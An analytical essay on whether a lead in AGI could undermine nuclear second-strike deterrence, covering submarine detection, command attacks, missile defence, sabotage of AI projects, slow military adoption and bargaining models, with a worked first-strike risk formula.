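A country that would lose every conventional battle may still be able to destroy its opponent's cities with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if this threat survives, the winner of the race to AGI won't rule the world. The threat depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

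In a 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that its leaders use to order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles that survive. They think AI could help with all three, but they doubt that any would work well enough to make an attack safe.

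Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and the ocean is so large and noisy that nuclear submarines have collided because neither crew detected the other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But the attacker would need enormous numbers of underwater drones, most of which can't operate for long, and would have to place some sensors in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also mislead the sensors by playing recordings of submarines. A study by Tom Stefanick, cited by Winter-Levy, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

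The attacker has to find every submarine, since Winter-Levy says one can carry as many as 200 warheads. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker must stand to gain before a first strike is worth the risk:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. Suppose D is 1,000, I is 10, and the enemy has ten submarines at sea:

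| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Gain needed to justify the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | about 690 |
| 99% | 90% | about 120 |
| 99.9% | 99% | about 20 |

Deterrence weakens quickly once success is almost certain, but AI that is merely very good at finding submarines leaves the attacker with a large risk. The table assumes that each submarine's fate is independent of the others, but one new detection method might reveal all ten, or one unexpected countermeasure might hide them all. The attacker couldn't test the whole plan in advance, so a president would have to trust an untested system's estimate.

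*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the formula to contrast nuclear standoffs with the race to AGI, where it assumes the loser cannot retaliate. If the loser can still launch a nuclear second strike, that contrast mostly disappears.

Attacking command systems looks easier, because there are far fewer targets. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) calls an attack that destroys a large share of American nuclear forces "extremely difficult to imagine", but treats an attack on the president and other top leaders as a particular concern. Governments have prepared for such attacks too. American leaders can move to aircraft, British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were killed. The threat from cyberattacks is the most uncertain, because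 outsiders can't tell how vulnerable secret command networks are.

Missile defence would make up for only a few weapons that the attacker failed to destroy. If one submarine launched 200 warheads and the defences stopped 95% of them, ten would still get through. According to Winter-Levy, a system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

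### The case against the second strike

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost has been the main protection for nuclear forces, and that AI could remove this protection. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI will be able to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The state leading in AI could then afford satellites that search the oceans for submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, which would kill fewer civilians and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

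Pimpale's figures leave some doubt about the size of the savings. At the two American rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70% of spending. If AI made all of that free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper parts and assembly. He thinks parts could become much cheaper, since the instrument a satellite uses to find its orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

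His missile defence example depends on an even bigger saving. It supposes that a missile costs $1 million and that the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only make the two cost the same. Equal costs would help a leader with a much larger economy, but the other side could still add decoys, which are usually cheaper than interceptors.

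Speed may threaten deterrence more than cost does. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI greatly speeds up research, an adversary may find weaknesses faster than a country can modify forces like these. Lalwani accepts that very rapid progress could change her conclusions.

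Some countermeasures are quick and simple, however, and don't require advanced AI. A country can hang netting over roads, build dummy missile launchers or drive the real ones faster. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* also describes Edward Geist's view that AI may help deception more than detection, which would make nuclear forces harder to find.

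*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that existing arsenals protect states only temporarily, and that even nuclear states will eventually lose their power without comparable AI. This is plausible if the leader's advantage keeps growing for decades, but rivals could copy the technology while their arsenals still protect them.

For now, the stronger case is that nuclear-armed states will still be able to retaliate, because a disarming strike has to work against submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command systems at the same moment. As long as they can retaliate, a lead in AI would not let one state dominate all others. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the leading state might still subdue many of the rest unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to take risks for them.

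Nuclear weapons fully protect a state only on matters it cares about enough to risk nuclear war. Winter-Levy says that contests between nuclear states depend more on resolve than on resources. He notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can put only limited pressure on Moscow over Russia's most important interests. A robot economy could make the economic gap between two nuclear states much larger without changing this limit.

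### Attacking the leader early

Rivals might act before they know whether their nuclear weapons still work. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage any project that seems likely to give a rival a strategic monopoly. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would begin by spying and could then secretly corrupt a model's training, openly attack a data centre's power and cooling systems, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

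Sabotage can temporarily close the gap between two countries. If an attack had stopped the faster country's growth for one of the two years in the robot example, both countries would have ended up with four times their original stock. But the faster country would pull ahead again, so its rival would have to keep attacking. Sabotage only delays the forecast outcomes unless it leads to an agreement.

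Sabotage may also become harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better surveillance could expose saboteurs, and that AI projects may learn to resist cyberattacks. Missile strikes would then be rivals' only option, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. Fear of nuclear retaliation also protects the leader's data centres from bombing, just as it protects the follower from conquest.

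Past cases suggest that governments attack weaker states' projects more readily than those of major powers. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

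### Getting the lead into the armed forces

Armed forces can take many years to adopt a technology that already works. The eight bottlenecks Steckler identifies in the American military and the Pentagon's preference for expensive drones suggest that a government could lead in AI for some time before its forces benefited much.

Binder considers slow adoption a minor problem. He argues that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference. That is reasonable for predicting whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but less convincing for predicting who wins, because the leader may be only a few years ahead. Suppose a rival gets a technology two years after the leader, but the leader's forces take five years to adopt it and the rival's take two. The rival will have it in service a year before the leader does.

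War can greatly speed up adoption. Ukraine's monthly robot missions, for example, more than quadrupled between January and October 2026. Countries at peace have less reason to hurry, so the first country to use AGI well in its military might be one already at war or planning an attack. Slow adoption therefore delays the outcome the forecasts predict, and prevents it only if rivals catch up during the delay.

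### Clean data and agreed goals

Lindsay doubts that military AI will work as well as civilian AI, even when armies adopt it. His argument builds on earlier work with the economist Avi Goldfarb and divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and sound judgement more valuable. For example, a weather model can predict rain, but someone still has to judge whether carrying an umbrella is worth the trouble.

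Businesses can often collect reliable data and agree on what the software should do because they have legal systems, shared technical standards and fairly stable customers. War tends to destroy these conditions. The enemy hides, lies and changes tactics, so old data may be a poor guide to the next battle. Officers and politicians also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Lindsay therefore expects armies that use more AI to depend more on people to repair the systems, find new data and decide what to do with the predictions.

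The Strategic Defense Initiative was an American plan of the 1980s for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. Programmers would have had to guess what enemy missiles and decoys looked like, and could never have tested the system in realistic conditions. In earlier wars they had fixed faulty software in the field, but a nuclear war would have lasted 30 to 90 minutes, which was too short for such repairs. An AI system built to disarm a nuclear power in one attack would have the same problems.

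Lindsay predicts that AI will work best in routine tasks such as supply and administration, and that winning battles with automated forces may lead to longer political conflicts. His reasons are largely the same as Gartzke's, but he adds that enemies will try to corrupt the data the machines depend on. The war in Ukraine partly fits this account, since robots there mostly carry supplies, and Russian drones that choose their own targets often choose badly.

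But Ukraine shows that war can produce useful data. Engineers there keep retraining targeting software as the enemy changes its camouflage, and steering a drone into a tank over the last 500 metres is a narrow task with a clear goal. Lindsay was writing about the machine learning of 2023, and described AGI as science fiction. A system that could do everything a staff officer does would supply some of the judgement he thinks only people can provide. It would still need information about the enemy, and its commanders would have to agree on what they wanted.

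His argument has little effect on the economic forecast, because a factory at home is the kind of orderly place where he expects AI to do well. A country might use AI to make huge numbers of simple weapons and leave the difficult decisions to people. His argument therefore gives good reason to doubt quick, fully automated victories over an enemy that adapts, but less reason to doubt that a lead in AI could produce a lead in equipment.

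### Bargains in place of wars

Fearon's argument implies that two sides would usually settle without fighting if both could see who would win. Suppose again that they dispute something worth 100 and that each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. When the leader is ahead by 4:1 and m = 1, the follower has a 20% chance of winning, so it can expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from a war. The leader can demand up to 90, and the follower should accept. When m = 2, the follower's chance falls to 6%. It can then expect 6 − 10 = −4 from a war, so it would do better to give up everything than to fight.

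A model of battle may therefore predict the terms of a bargain better than it predicts a war. The leader would be just as dominant, but its rivals might make a series of concessions without ever being decisively defeated in battle.

The danger is greater earlier in the race, while the two sides are still equal. The follower then has a 50% chance of winning and can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war. If it waits two years, it may have to accept 10, so it has a reason to fight at once, like the declining country Fearon described. Nuclear weapons make such a war much less attractive, since the follower could lose far more from retaliation than the 30 points it hopes to save.

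Secrecy makes bargaining harder still. A government that had learned to track its rival's submarines could demand large concessions, but it would first have to convince the rival that it could track them. Any convincing proof would help the rival work out how to hide them again.
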